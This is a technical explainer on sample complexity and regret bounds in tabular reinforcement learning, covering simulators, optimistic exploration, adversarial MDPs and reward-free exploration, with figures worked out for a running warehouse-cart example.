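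For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the value is 5.26. Raising p to 0.918 raises the value to 5.76, so a learner that needs the value to within 0.5 must detect a difference of 0.018 in a probability. The standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.3, so about 270 samples are needed to bring the standard error down to 0.018. When the learner knows the transitions, a value difference of 0.5 can correspond to a reward difference of 0.05, and the same calculation gives 100 samples. For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.99, the two sample counts are about 250,000 and 10,000. The ratio of the first count to the second rises from 2.7 to 25 as the effective horizon rises from 10 to 100.

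In general, the variance of an outcome is about 1−γ, and the difference to detect is of order (1−γ)²ε. The number of samples needed is on the order of the variance divided by the square of the difference, which is 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in the original proof of the lower bound. For example, the proof assumes that an estimate for one state-action pair can ignore samples from the others, although all pairs in its example share the same unknown probability. Their replacement proof uses an example with one slightly better action hidden among all the pairs. It shows that a learner that fixes its sampling plan in advance needs on the order of SA·log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. For learners that choose where to sample next based on earlier results, they list a lower bound from 2020 with the same cubic dependence on 1/(1−γ) and a smaller logarithm.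 The cubic dependence therefore doesn't rely on the flawed proof.

Zurek and Chen also prove an upper bound that matches their lower bound up to a constant, but the constant is enormous. For a policy within 0.1 of the best with 95% confidence, their upper bound for the cart is about 110 billion calls and their lower bound is about 600. The theory describes quite exactly how the number of calls grows with S, A, the horizon and the accuracy, but it is much less useful for predicting that number in a particular project.

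### From accurate values to a good policy

In 2012, Azar and colleagues proved their upper bound for estimating the optimal values, with ε below 1. But a learner needs a policy, and finding one that is equally accurate may take more samples. If the estimated value of each push is within ε' of the truth, the policy that picks the push with the highest estimate can lose up to 2ε'/(1−γ), as Even-Dar and colleagues note. Estimating the values accurately enough to offset this loss would multiply the number of samples by another factor of order 1/(1−γ)², or 100 for the cart.

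Planning in the counted model avoids that loss, but this is harder to prove. The chosen policy and its value function both depend on the samples, so we can no longer treat the value function as fixed. A proof that covers every possible value function would bring back the factor S. The 2013 journal version of Azar and colleagues' work avoids that factor only for ε up to 1/√((1−γ)S). This limit is 0.71 for the cart, but it would be 0.07 with 2,000 cells.

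Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, removed the dependence on S from the range. To analyse the samples from cell 7, they imagine a counted model in which the cart stays in cell 7 forever once it arrives, and in which cell 7 has a preset value u. The optimal values of this altered model don't use any samples from cell 7, so they are fixed with respect to those samples. If u equals cell 7's optimal value in the original counted model, the two models have the same optimal values everywhere. Nobody knows this u in advance, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible values. It handles a single line of value functions instead of a 20-dimensional set, and the size of the grid affects the sample count only through a logarithm.

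Their result holds for ε up to 1/√(1−γ). This easily covers the cart's target, but it can exclude useful targets when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.999, values can reach 1,000, but the range ends at about 32, so a target error of 100 falls outside it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to every ε up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value. They add a tiny random amount to each reward before planning, so that the best policy in the counted model is clearly separated from the others. Alternatively, the learner can plan with the original rewards and take the first action on a fixed list that comes within a tiny random margin of the best. Zurek and Chen later proved that the unmodified counted model also works over the full range, without the extra logarithmic factors of earlier proofs.

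| Proof that planning in the counted model needs order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) calls | Largest ε covered | The cart |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 version | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 0.71 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1/√(1−γ) | 3.2 |
| Li and colleagues, with modified planning | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Zurek and Chen, without modification | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |

The range of ε that a theorem covers also determines the smallest budget for which it is useful. Ignoring logarithms, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires at least SA/(1−γ)² = 8,000 calls for the cart, while Li and colleagues' requires SA/(1−γ) = 800. With fewer than SA/(1−γ) calls, no learner can guarantee a policy better than a random guess.

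Episodes of fixed length are easier to analyse if P varies by step, because the estimated value of a cell at step four uses only samples from step four onward and is therefore independent of the samples from step three. Li and colleagues show that ordinary planning then needs on the order of H³/ε² samples for each cell, push and step, for any ε up to H. This gives the 3.2 million transitions for the ten-step cart. If the cart's rewards also vary by step, the known-transition baseline is SAH³/ε² = 320,000, so the ratio between the two counts is again ten.

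These results also show that a learner can plan well with a very poor estimate of P. Suppose there are 100,000 cells and a push is equally likely to lead to any of them. With 4,000 samples, at least 96% of the cells never appear in the data for that push, so the L1 distance between P̂ and P is at least 1.92 out of a possible 2. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, 4,000 samples per pair would still be enough to find a policy within 0.5 of the best.

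### The extra factor, and when it disappears

In the worst case, then, not knowing the transitions multiplies the number of calls by about 1/(1−γ) compared with the noisy-reward baseline. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, derive both costs in a single formula. They estimate the value of a fixed policy when P and r are both unknown, and prove upper and lower bounds for the error of order

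(1/(1−γ)) · √(log S/n) · (r_max/√(1−γ) + ϱ),

where r_max is the largest average reward and ϱ measures the noise in the rewards, roughly as a standard deviation. The ϱ term remains when the learner knows P. The other term is the cost of estimating the transitions. If the noise is about as large as the rewards, the transitions need 1/(1−γ) times as many samples.

This factor is small when the horizon is short. At γ = 0.5 it is 2, and in a problem with one step there is no next state to predict. It also shrinks when the next state's value is nearly certain. Pananjady and Wainwright show that we can replace r_max/√(1−γ) with the largest standard deviation of the next state's value. Their proof uses a median of several averages instead of a single average, because the median is less sensitive to rare, extreme outcomes. If that standard deviation is no larger than the reward noise, the extra factor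 disappears. For example, the earlier push from cell 7 reaches cell 8 with probability 0.8. If the cells are worth 5.5 and 6, the next state's value has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the learner knows that the transitions are deterministic, it needs only one call per pair to learn them.

Pananjady and Wainwright simulated a two-state problem and varied the difference between the states' rewards. When one state had a reward of 1 and the other 0, the error grew roughly as the effective horizon to the power 1.5, as in the worst case. When the rewards differed by only 1−γ, the exponent was about 0.5, lower than the exponent of 1 for noisy rewards with known transitions.

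The factor can also be small if the cart can get from any cell to any other in a few pushes. The optimal values of the cells then differ by only a few units, however long the horizon is. Zurek and Chen prove that the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values can replace one factor of the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a difference of 5, the extra factor is about 5 instead of 100.

Partial knowledge of the transitions also helps. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) studies a learner that starts with an approximate model, such as an imperfect simulator of the real environment. The learner can use the model to rule out clearly bad actions and sample only the rest. How many samples this saves depends on how far apart the values of good and bad actions are in the approximate model.

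### When it is safe to assume that the reward is known

Most of these papers treat r as known. Agarwal and colleagues justify this in a footnote. If the rewards are unknown, SA extra samples are enough to learn them when they are deterministic, and SA/((1−γ)²ε²) are enough when they are noisy. Both counts are small next to the number of samples needed to learn the transitions. If each simulator call also returns a reward, the learner doesn't need extra calls. The cart's 320,000 transition samples would come with 320,000 reward samples, ten times the baseline.

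This argument assumes that the reward noise is not much larger than the rewards. In Pananjady and Wainwright's formula, the reward term becomes the larger of the two terms when the reward noise ϱ exceeds r_max/√(1−γ), which is about 3.2 times the largest average reward when γ = 0.9.

Sparse rewards can easily exceed this limit. Suppose each push earns a reward of 1 with probability at most 0.01, and 0 otherwise. Average rewards are then at most 0.01 and values at most 0.1, so a target of 10% of the maximum means ε = 0.01. The standard deviation of the reward is about 0.1, ten times the largest average. Without constants and logarithms, estimating the rewards takes about 9,900 samples per pair, and estimating the transitions takes about 1,000.

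The problem is worse when rewards have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are so common that the variance may be infinite. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that learning such rewards eventually becomes harder than learning the transitions. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) gives a lower bound on regret, with one term for the rewards and one for the transitions, for problems where both are linear in d features. The transition term is d√(H³K). If the rewards have finite moments only up to order 1.5, the reward term is dHK^(2/3), which exceeds the transition term after about H³ episodes, or 1,000 for the cart.

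When people supply the rewards, a reward sample may cost far more than a transition sample. Suppose a person charges $1 to rate a push and a simulator call costs a hundredth of a cent. The cart's 32,000 ratings would cost $32,000, and its 320,000 simulator calls would cost $32. Rewards would then account for nearly all of the budget, even though they are the lower-order term in the sample count.

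Raters can also be consistently wrong, and more ratings do not correct that. If a rater scores one push 0.05 too high every time, a policy that uses that push at every step will look up to 0.05/(1−γ) = 0.5 better than it is, which equals the entire error allowed for the final policy.

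## What unknown transitions add when rewards are observed while acting

A cart that learns by driving gets samples only along the routes it takes, and exploring a poor route earns it less reward. Not knowing the transitions raises the worst-case regret by a factor of about √H. It raises the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by a factor of about H, which for the cart means an increase from 32,000 to 320,000.

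If the cart always plans with its current estimates, it may settle early on a mediocre route and never collect the data it needs to find a better one. Occasional random pushes are a poor remedy, because a cell that the cart can reach only by ten particular pushes in a row would take about a million episodes (4¹⁰) to find by chance. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) note in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that methods using this kind of random exploration can take exponentially long to learn.

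### Optimism and its two bonuses

Most algorithms with good guarantees rely on optimism instead. The learner gives each push the highest value that is still plausible given the data, then follows the policy that looks best under those values. Either the values are accurate and the policy is good, or they are too high and running the cart with that policy collects data that lower them.

The bonus is the amount the learner adds to an estimate. Suppose the cart has made a certain push 100 times at step one. The average reward has a standard error of at most 0.05, so a reward bonus of about that size makes sense, although real algorithms use several standard errors. The transition bonus may have to be much larger, because the next cell is worth between 0 and 9. Its value has a standard deviation of at most 4.5, so the average over 100 tries has a standard error of up to 0.45.

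Planning carries both bonuses back to earlier steps, because a cell becomes more attractive when it leads to a push with a high value. But the learner can add the reward bonuses to r̂ before it starts planning and treat the sum as an ordinary reward. A transition bonus depends on how much the values of the possible next cells differ, and the learner only finds those values by planning. It therefore has to calculate the transition bonuses during planning, working backwards from step ten. (It could assume the largest possible difference everywhere, but the bonuses would then be larger than necessary.)

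Azar, Osband and Munos call their algorithm UCBVI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". A simple version uses the largest possible difference in the next cell's value, and a refined version uses the estimated variance of that value. If the push leads to cells worth 5.5 and 6 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the standard error after 100 tries is 0.02 instead of 0.45. The refined version also adds terms because the values are estimates.

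The published bonuses are very conservative. In a run of 320,000 episodes with 95% confidence, the simple bonus for the cart is about 1,700/√n after n tries of a push. It stays above 10, the largest possible return, for about the first 28,000 tries, during which the data don't affect that push's value.

We can estimate the regret by adding up the bonuses. The optimistic value is at least as high as the true value of the best policy, so the loss in an episode is at most the amount by which the learner overvalues its own policy. Up to a constant, that amount is the sum of the bonuses along the cart's route. In the worst case, the K episodes are spread evenly over the 800 combinations of cell, push and step, so each combination is tried K/80 times. Bonuses of 1/√n add up to about 2√n over n tries, so the reward bonuses total about 800·2√(K/80), which is of order H√(SAK).

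The transition bonuses add up to order √(H³SAK), which is √H times the total for the rewards. Each transition bonus can be H times larger than a reward bonus, which by itself would give H²√(SAK), but the ten steps share one total variance, as they did with a simulator, and this removes a factor of √H.

### Near-optimal regret when the rewards stay fixed

Azar, Osband and Munos assume known rewards and remark that unknown random rewards would pose no real difficulty. A likely reason is that the reward bonuses contribute the smaller part of the regret in the sums above.

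For transitions that vary by step, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* gives UCBVI's regret bound as √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound, and the second doesn't grow with K. For the cart over 320,000 episodes, the first term is 160,000, or 0.5 per episode, and the second is 1.6 million, or 5 per episode. The bound therefore guarantees an average loss of at most 0.5 only after about 4.4 million episodes, and the first term exceeds the second only after 32 million.

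Earlier proofs needed this warm-up period because they had to control errors in the whole table P̂, which has on the order of S² entries for each push and step. The difficulty, as with a simulator, is that the estimated values depend on the same data as P̂. The same paper overcomes this for a modified version of another optimistic algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation. It proves regret of order min(√(SAH³K), HK) for every K ≥ 1, where HK is the most that any learner can lose. The bound has no warm-up term, but it includes the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. Taken literally, this would multiply the cart's 320,000 episodes by more than five million. Most of that factor probably comes from the proof, but no known theorem guarantees anything close to 320,000 episodes for the cart.

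The paper also shows that the same algorithm does better on easier problems. The value of the best policy can replace one factor of H in the bound, so if that policy earns only 2 of the possible 10, the number of episodes falls from 320,000 to 64,000. If the floor is barely slippery, the main term nearly disappears, leaving a total regret of order SAH², or 8,000 for the cart.

### Rewards that change every episode

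When rewards are fixed, most of these papers assume that r is known, so a learner that also knew P would have nothing to learn. This prevents a clean comparison with the known-dynamics case. But when rewards change every episode, the problem is still hard even if P is known.

In an adversarial MDP, P stays fixed, but the reward table may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The literature uses losses between 0 and 1 in place of rewards. In the warehouse, the loss for a push could be the delay from other traffic, which varies daily. The learner commits to a policy before it sees the episode's losses, and its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. Under bandit feedback, it sees losses only for the pushes it makes, while under full information it sees the whole table after each episode.

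These papers count states over all steps, so **S = 200 for the cart from here to the end of the section**.

When P is known, Zimin and Neu's 2013 algorithm has regret of order √(HSAK) under bandit feedback. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, as Li and Tsuchiya (2026) note in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*. The algorithm chooses an occupancy measure rather than a policy, which simplifies the problem because the expected loss, like the value, is linear in the occupancy measure.

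The learner also has to estimate losses that it usually doesn't see. Suppose the policy makes a certain push in the far corner in one episode out of 100, and the loss there is 0.7. The learner records 0.7/0.01 = 70 when that push happens and 0 otherwise. These values average 0.7, so the estimate is unbiased, but the learner needs P to calculate the probability of 0.01.

The learning rate η controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to each episode. Reacting too slowly adds about H/η to the total regret, and reacting to noise in the recorded losses adds about ηSA per episode. The best η makes these two parts equal and gives a regret of about √(HSAK) over K episodes. For the cart, the average regret falls to 0.5 after HSA/ε² = 10·200·4/0.25 = 32,000 episodes. Even then, the learner may not have a good policy for the next day's losses, which could be entirely new.

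### Why revealing every loss doesn't help

When P is unknown, the regret is at least of order H√(SAK). *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves this with an example that we can restate for a warehouse. The cart starts in a waiting room and chooses when to leave. It drives through branching corridors, where every push works as intended, to one of many end cells, and makes one more push there. That push leads to a good cell or a bad cell with equal probability, except that one particular push, in one particular end cell at one particular step, is slightly more likely to lead to the good cell. The cart then stays where it lands for the rest of the episode. Only the good cell gives a reward, which is 1 per step from a fixed step onward, so the cart loses nothing by waiting.

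The learner has to find this push among on the order of SA candidates. This is like a multi-armed bandit with that many arms and a prize of order H, which has regret of order H√(SAK). Domingues and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form with a small constant, about 1/118. For a problem of the cart's size over 320,000 episodes, their bound is only about 1,400, while the formula without the constant gives 160,000.

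All versions of this warehouse have the same rewards and differ only in the location of the lucky push, which P determines. A learner that knows every reward still has to try the pushes to find the lucky one, so the lower bound also holds under full information, as Zhang (2026) points out in *B²OMD*.

This makes full information far more useful when P is known. Zimin and Neu's algorithm then has regret of order H√K, according to Zhang, so the cart needs H²/ε² = 400 episodes. When P is unknown, the cart needs 320,000 episodes with or without full information. Not knowing the transitions multiplies the number of episodes by 10 under bandit feedback and by 800 under full information.

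Unknown transitions add regret even when the losses never change. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) show in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* that for any algorithm there is an MDP with constant, fully revealed losses on which the algorithm's regret is of order H√(SAK). A learner that knew the transitions P could compute the best policy after the first episode and incur no further regret.

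Their paper, from June 2026, also measures how much the transitions matter in an easier problem. Its regret bound has a term of order √(S²A·Q), where Q is the variance of the next cell's value, summed over every push the cart makes in all episodes. The other main term vanishes when the losses are constant. If every push leads to a cell worth 5.5 with probability 0.2 or 6 with probability 0.8, Q grows by 0.4 per episode, compared with a maximum of 25, so the transition term is about eight times smaller than in the worst case. The lower bound has S where this term has S², so the regret bound may still be too high by a factor of √S.

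Losses drawn at random from a fixed distribution can be easier still. If the best action in each state is also better than the others by a clear margin, the algorithm in *The best of both worlds* (Jin, Huang and Luo, 2021) has regret that grows only with the square of log K, even when P is unknown.

### Where the surplus √S came from

For six years, the best upper bound on regret under bandit feedback with unknown transitions was HS√(AK), from the UOB-REPS algorithm that Chi Jin and co-authors published in 2020. This bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √S. For the cart, that factor is √200 ≈ 14, which multiplies the number of episodes by 200, from 320,000 to 64 million.

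UOB-REPS extends Zimin and Neu's method. It keeps a set of all transition probabilities consistent with the data and chooses an occupancy measure that is possible under at least one member of this set. Because the true probability of the push is unknown, it divides an observed loss by the highest probability that any member of the set allows. If this is 0.0125 for the push in the far corner, the learner records 0.7/0.0125 = 56 instead of 70. The recorded losses then average 0.56 instead of 0.7, and this underestimate encourages exploration just as bonuses do.

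Zhang traces the surplus to two errors in this procedure. The learner misjudges how often its policy visits each state (the occupancy measure), and the losses it records are too low on average. Jin and co-authors bounded both errors using the L1 distance between the true transitions and the other members of the set, and they allowed the next state's value to vary over its full range. For a simulator, the same two simplifications raised the cart's count from 320,000 to 64 million calls.

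UCBVI avoids most of this because it can compare its estimates with the optimal value function, which is fixed. When the losses change, the relevant value function depends on the current policy and the current losses, and under bandit feedback the learner doesn't see most of those losses.

*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) was the first paper to remove the surplus √S under bandit feedback. Its bound is H^(5/2)·√(SAK), which is an improvement only if S exceeds H³. For the cart, S is 200 and H³ is 1,000, so the episode count rises to 320 million.

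### Two ways to reach the lower bound

Two other papers from the same month prove a regret bound of H√(SAK), ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. The bound in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) holds with high probability, while Zhang's is for the expected regret.

Li and Tsuchiya add the estimated transition error to the losses. Suppose P̂ gives the cart equal chances of reaching two cells with expected remaining losses of 3 and 4, so the learner predicts 3.5. The difference from the prediction is −0.5 if the cart reaches the first cell and +0.5 if it reaches the second. If the true probability of the first cell is 0.8, the correct prediction is 3.2 and the differences average −0.3, which is exactly the error in the learner's prediction. The learner can calculate each difference from what it observes. Adding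 these differences to the recorded losses corrects for the transition error on average, so the proof no longer requires bounding that error by an L1 distance.

As a result, P̂ only has to be accurate to within a fixed relative error. The algorithm estimates the probability of each transition (state, action and next state) only once, after seeing that transition a set number of times.

Li and Tsuchiya also avoid dividing by an unknown probability, by refining a method that Kulkarni and colleagues use. In the simplest case, the policy stays the same. The learner sees the loss of 0.7 in the far corner and counts it again in every later episode until the cart next makes that push. Since this happens in one episode out of 100, the learner counts the loss about 100 times on average, which gives the right total of 70 without knowing the 0.01.

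Li and Tsuchiya replace the sudden stop with a weight that shrinks gradually, depending on how often later episodes reach the same push. If the policy has changed, the algorithm corrects with the ratio of the old and new probabilities of each action along the route. The ratio doesn't need the transition probabilities, because they are the same under both policies and cancel. If the policy has changed too much for the ratios to be reliable, the algorithm uses an upper bound on the visiting probability for the older losses.

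Zhang keeps the basic design of UOB-REPS but adds a bias to the recorded losses. Let Ṽ be an estimate of the current policy's expected remaining loss from each state. The bias for each push is the expected Ṽ of the next state minus the Ṽ of the current one. Under the true transitions, these terms cancel along the route, except for the Ṽ of the starting state, so they change every policy's total loss by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

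When the transitions are slightly wrong, the additions don't fully cancel, and what remains offsets most of the error in the occupancy measure. Suppose P̂ puts 0.1 of the probability in the wrong cells. If the values of those cells can differ by 10, the error without the bias is up to 1. With the bias, only the error in Ṽ matters. If Ṽ is always within 0.5 of the truth, its errors in any two cells differ by at most 1, so the remaining error is at most 0.1.

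The gain increases with more data. With 100 times as many samples, the errors in P̂ and Ṽ are each about ten times smaller, so their product is about 100 times smaller. Over 10,000 visits, errors of 1/n add up to about 10, compared with about 200 for errors of 1/√n. The total transition error therefore grows only logarithmically with K.

To estimate Ṽ, the learner needs several episodes with the same policy. Zhang's algorithm therefore holds the policy fixed for blocks of about 2S/H episodes, or 40 for the cart. It uses the losses from one half of a block to estimate Ṽ and the next states from the other half to construct the bias, which keeps the two estimates independent. It assigns the halves by coin toss because the losses may change within a block.

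Data from the block can also be used to correct the recorded losses. In the far corner, the learner divides by 0.0125 instead of 0.01, so it records 80% of the true loss on average. Zhang multiplies each recorded loss by a factor that depends on how often the cart reached the cell during the block. Ignoring a small stabilising term, this raises the average to 96%, because the correction squares the 20% shortfall, reducing it to 4%.

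In both papers, the unknown transitions still increase the bound by a factor of √H, but the factor now comes from noise in the numbers the algorithm uses to update its policy. In Li and Tsuchiya's proof, the differences between predicted and actual values can be as large as the whole remaining loss, and the noise term rises from ηSA to ηHSA per episode. Balancing this term against H/η gives a bound of H√(SAK) instead of √(HSAK).

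| Setting with changing losses, S = 200 | Regret | Episodes for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| P known, full information | H√K | 400 |
| P known, bandit feedback | √(HSAK) | 32,000 |
| P unknown, UOB-REPS (2020) | HS√(AK) | 64,000,000 |
| P unknown, Kulkarni and colleagues | H^(5/2)·√(SAK) | 320,000,000 |
| P unknown, Li and Tsuchiya; Zhang | H√(SAK) | 320,000 |
| P unknown, lower bound, even with full information | H√(SAK) | 320,000 |

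The counts omit constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K.

### How large the omitted terms are

Both new bounds contain a very large term that doesn't grow with K. In Zhang's bound, this term is of order S⁵A, or about 1.3 trillion for the cart, so it would take about 2.6 trillion episodes to bring its contribution to the average regret down to 0.5. In Li and Tsuchiya's bound, the term is of order H²S³A²·max(SA, H²), and reaching 0.5 would take about 20 trillion episodes.

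The two papers settle how regret grows once K is very large, but they don't show that 320,000 episodes are enough for the cart when the losses change. UOB-REPS still has the better guarantee for the cart, which takes 64 million episodes if we count only the main term of its bound. The figure of 320,000 is more credible with fixed rewards because the bound for Monotonic Value Propagation has no such additional term, although the figure still omits that bound's constants and logarithms.

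The new algorithms also need a lot of computation because they solve an optimisation problem over all occupancy measures in every episode or block. Policy optimisation needs less because it updates the action probabilities in each state separately. In October 2026, Li and Tsuchiya reduced its regret to HS√(AK), the same as UOB-REPS. It is still unknown whether policy optimisation can reach H√(SAK).

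## Exploring first, for a reward that comes later

A learner doesn't have to see any rewards while it explores. The cart can drive around the floor for many episodes, record only where its pushes lead, and receive the reward afterwards. It then estimates P̂ from the records and plans with P̂ and the new reward, without collecting any more data. If the reward comes from a short list that someone fixed in advance, the main term of the best bound is about 320,000 episodes for the cart, the same as for a learner that sees the reward from the start. Data good enough for every possible reward take S times as many, or 6.4 million. (S is again the 20 cells available at each step, and the figures omit constants and logarithms.)

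*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version in which exploration has to work for every reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses "reward-agnostic" for the version with a fixed list of rewards.

### When to explore first

As Jin and colleagues point out, designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until it produces the behaviour they want. A learner that starts again after every change needs new episodes each time. For the cart, 20 rounds of 320,000 episodes add up to 6.4 million, the same number needed to explore once for all rewards. With more than about S different rewards, exploring first takes fewer episodes.

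Exploring first can also make sense for a single reward if people have to supply it. The cart can drive overnight unattended, and a person can rate its pushes afterward. By then the records show which cells the cart can reach, so the rater wastes no time on the others. Li and colleagues mention recommendation systems, where a user's response may arrive long after the recommendation.

The method is a poor choice if the cart has to do useful work while it learns, because a cart that ignores rewards can lose up to 10 in every episode. If only the final policy matters, ignoring rewards does little harm in the worst case. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that exploitation (using actions that already look good) probably helps only to keep regret low, not to find a good policy faster. On an easy floor, however, a learner that sees the rewards can soon skip regions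 that clearly don't matter, while one that explores first has to visit them all.

### From an exploration policy to a plan

Ridel and Cohen give an algorithm for both versions of the problem. It first searches for an exploration policy, a way of driving that reaches every part of the floor often enough. During this stage, the cart receives an artificial reward of 1/(c+n) for a push it has already made n times in the same cell at the same step. The constant c is about 83,000 for the cart, so the reward for a push falls to half its initial value after about 83,000 tries.

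The learner sets the whole table of artificial rewards itself, and the rewards change after every episode, so this is an adversarial MDP with full information. Ridel and Cohen choose the policies with an algorithm closely related to UOB-REPS. The exploration policy is the average of all the policies from this stage, and the cart can follow it by picking one of them at random before each episode.

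Earlier work by Jin and colleagues treated every cell at every step as a separate goal. For the cart, that means 200 learning problems, each with a reward of 1 for being in one cell at one step. Each problem starts with no knowledge of the floor. Ridel and Cohen's single run uses what the cart learns on the way to one cell to reach the others.

Next, the algorithm runs the exploration policy on the cart for a fixed number of episodes and counts the resulting transitions. Transitions from the same episode depend on one another, which complicates the proof. The algorithm therefore splits the episodes randomly into two halves and uses one half to decide how many samples to keep from the other, so that the proof can treat the kept samples as independent.

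When the reward arrives, the algorithm plans backwards from step ten. The estimated value of a push is

r + Σ over s' of P̂(s'|s,a)·V̂(s') − b, but never less than 0,

where b is a penalty for uncertainty. Up to constants and logarithms, b is σ̂/√n + H/n, where n is the number of samples for that push and σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the next cell's value. It has the same form as the exploration bonuses used by optimistic learners, but the opposite sign. An optimistic learner that overvalues a push will try it and find out. After exploration has ended, nothing corrects such an error.

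In the earlier example of the winner's curse, a rarely tried push worth 4.5 looked better than a well-tested push worth 5 about one time in six. With a penalty of two standard errors, this happens less than one time in 300.

If the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, the estimated value of the chosen policy never exceeds its real value. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the routes of the best policy. Poor data elsewhere don't matter, because the penalties keep the planner from overvaluing pushes there. But the best policy isn't known during exploration, so the cart needs good data along the routes of every policy.

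### Why it works to spread the visits

Let μ_h(s,a) be the probability that the exploration policy makes push a in cell s at step h. Suppose we could choose the policy that maximises the sum of log μ_h(s,a) over all 800 combinations, assuming that the cart can reach them all. The logarithm falls without limit as μ approaches zero, so this policy gives every combination a positive probability.

Now replace a small fraction of the exploration episodes with episodes of some other policy, whose occupancy measure is d. At the maximum, this can't increase the sum. The derivative of log μ is 1/μ, so

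Σ (d − μ)/μ ≤ 0, and therefore Σ d/μ ≤ SAH = 800.

This holds for every policy d at once. The exploration policy only has to visit each place often enough relative to how often any other policy might visit it. The far corner, which the cart can rarely reach, therefore needs far fewer visits than a cell it can always reach.

After N episodes, the cart has about Nμ samples for each combination, so the standard error of the next cell's expected value is σ/√(Nμ). We weight these errors by how often the best policy makes each push and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

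Σ d·σ/√(Nμ) ≤ √(Σ d·σ²) · √(Σ d/(Nμ)) ≤ H · √(SAH/N) = √(SAH³/N).

The first square root is at most H because the steps of an episode share one total variance. The second is small because of how the visits are spread. Setting the result equal to ε gives N = SAH³/ε² = 320,000. Li and colleagues give this derivation. A shorter sketch by Ridel and Cohen leaves out σ and gets H² instead of H³, which is too low for transitions that vary by step.

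The cart can't compute μ in advance because P is unknown, but the artificial rewards provide an approximate solution. A reward of 1/(c+n) is roughly proportional to 1/μ, the derivative of the quantity to be maximised, so a learner that collects these rewards moves towards the maximum. The constant c keeps the rewards bounded for combinations that the cart has hardly visited.

Some combinations remain too rare to learn. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Ridel and Cohen's threshold for the cart is one visit in 16,000 episodes. Under any policy, pushes below this threshold happen at most 800/16,000 = 0.05 times per episode in total. Even if each one lost the full return of 10, the loss would be at most 0.5, and the constants in the proof reduce this to a third of ε.

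A more familiar way to spread visits is to maximise the entropy of the states the cart visits. Jin and colleagues found that an existing algorithm of this kind has to solve the problem so accurately that the number of episodes it needs grows with S⁵.

### The price of serving every reward

The derivation above assumes that V is fixed before the cart samples the transitions. As with a simulator, being accurate for all value functions at once takes more samples. In Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, the main term of the reward-free penalty is up to about √S times larger, which raises the number of episodes by a factor of S.

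Jin and colleagues proved the first bound of order S²A/ε² for this problem. Its main term, H⁵S²A/ε², is 640 million episodes for the cart, and the 200 separate learning problems add about 13 trillion more. Later in 2020, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues reduced the order to H³S²A/ε², or 6.4 million episodes, in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*.

Their algorithm, RF-Express, sends the cart along the route with the largest remaining uncertainty in every episode, without first looking for an exploration policy. The cart stops when a bound on the error of every policy, under every reward, is small enough. The exploration bonuses shrink as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. A bonus based on σ/√n would need σ, which the cart can't calculate without a reward. But the total variance over an episode is at most H² for any reward, so Ménard and colleagues can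 separate it from the visit counts with the same inequality as above. The remaining term depends only on 1/n. When the number of tries rises from 100 to 400, the bonus falls to a quarter of its earlier size rather than half, so the cart moves on sooner to places it knows less well.

The constants are again so large that, at 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that the cart will stop within about 25 quadrillion episodes.

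### The packing construction

An example shows why the factor S is necessary. From a single cell, each push moves the cart to one of 20 final cells, where it stays. The probabilities are nearly equal, but each push makes some final cells more likely and others less likely, by a relative amount of up to ε. The learner knows everything except these probabilities.

If the learner knew the values of the final cells, it would need to estimate only one average per push, which takes about 1/ε² samples however many cells there are. Now suppose the learner is given the values only after it has explored, and they can be anything between 0 and 1. By asking it for a good policy under many different sets of values, we can work out which final cells each push makes more likely. If the learner answers correctly every time, its data must have contained that information.

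Jin and colleagues make this precise with a packing, a large collection of possible probability tables that all differ substantially. Its size grows exponentially with the number of final cells, so identifying the right table takes a number of bits proportional to S for each push. Each sample provides only about ε² bits because the probabilities are nearly equal. The learner therefore needs on the order of S/ε² samples per push, or SA/ε² in total.

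The proof then places many such cells at the ends of branching corridors, as in the warehouse from the regret lower bound. The number of these cells is also proportional to S, and each has its own unknown probabilities, which gives a lower bound of S²A/ε². If the final cells give reward on every remaining step, small differences in probability affect the total reward H times as much, and the bound rises to H²S²A/ε².

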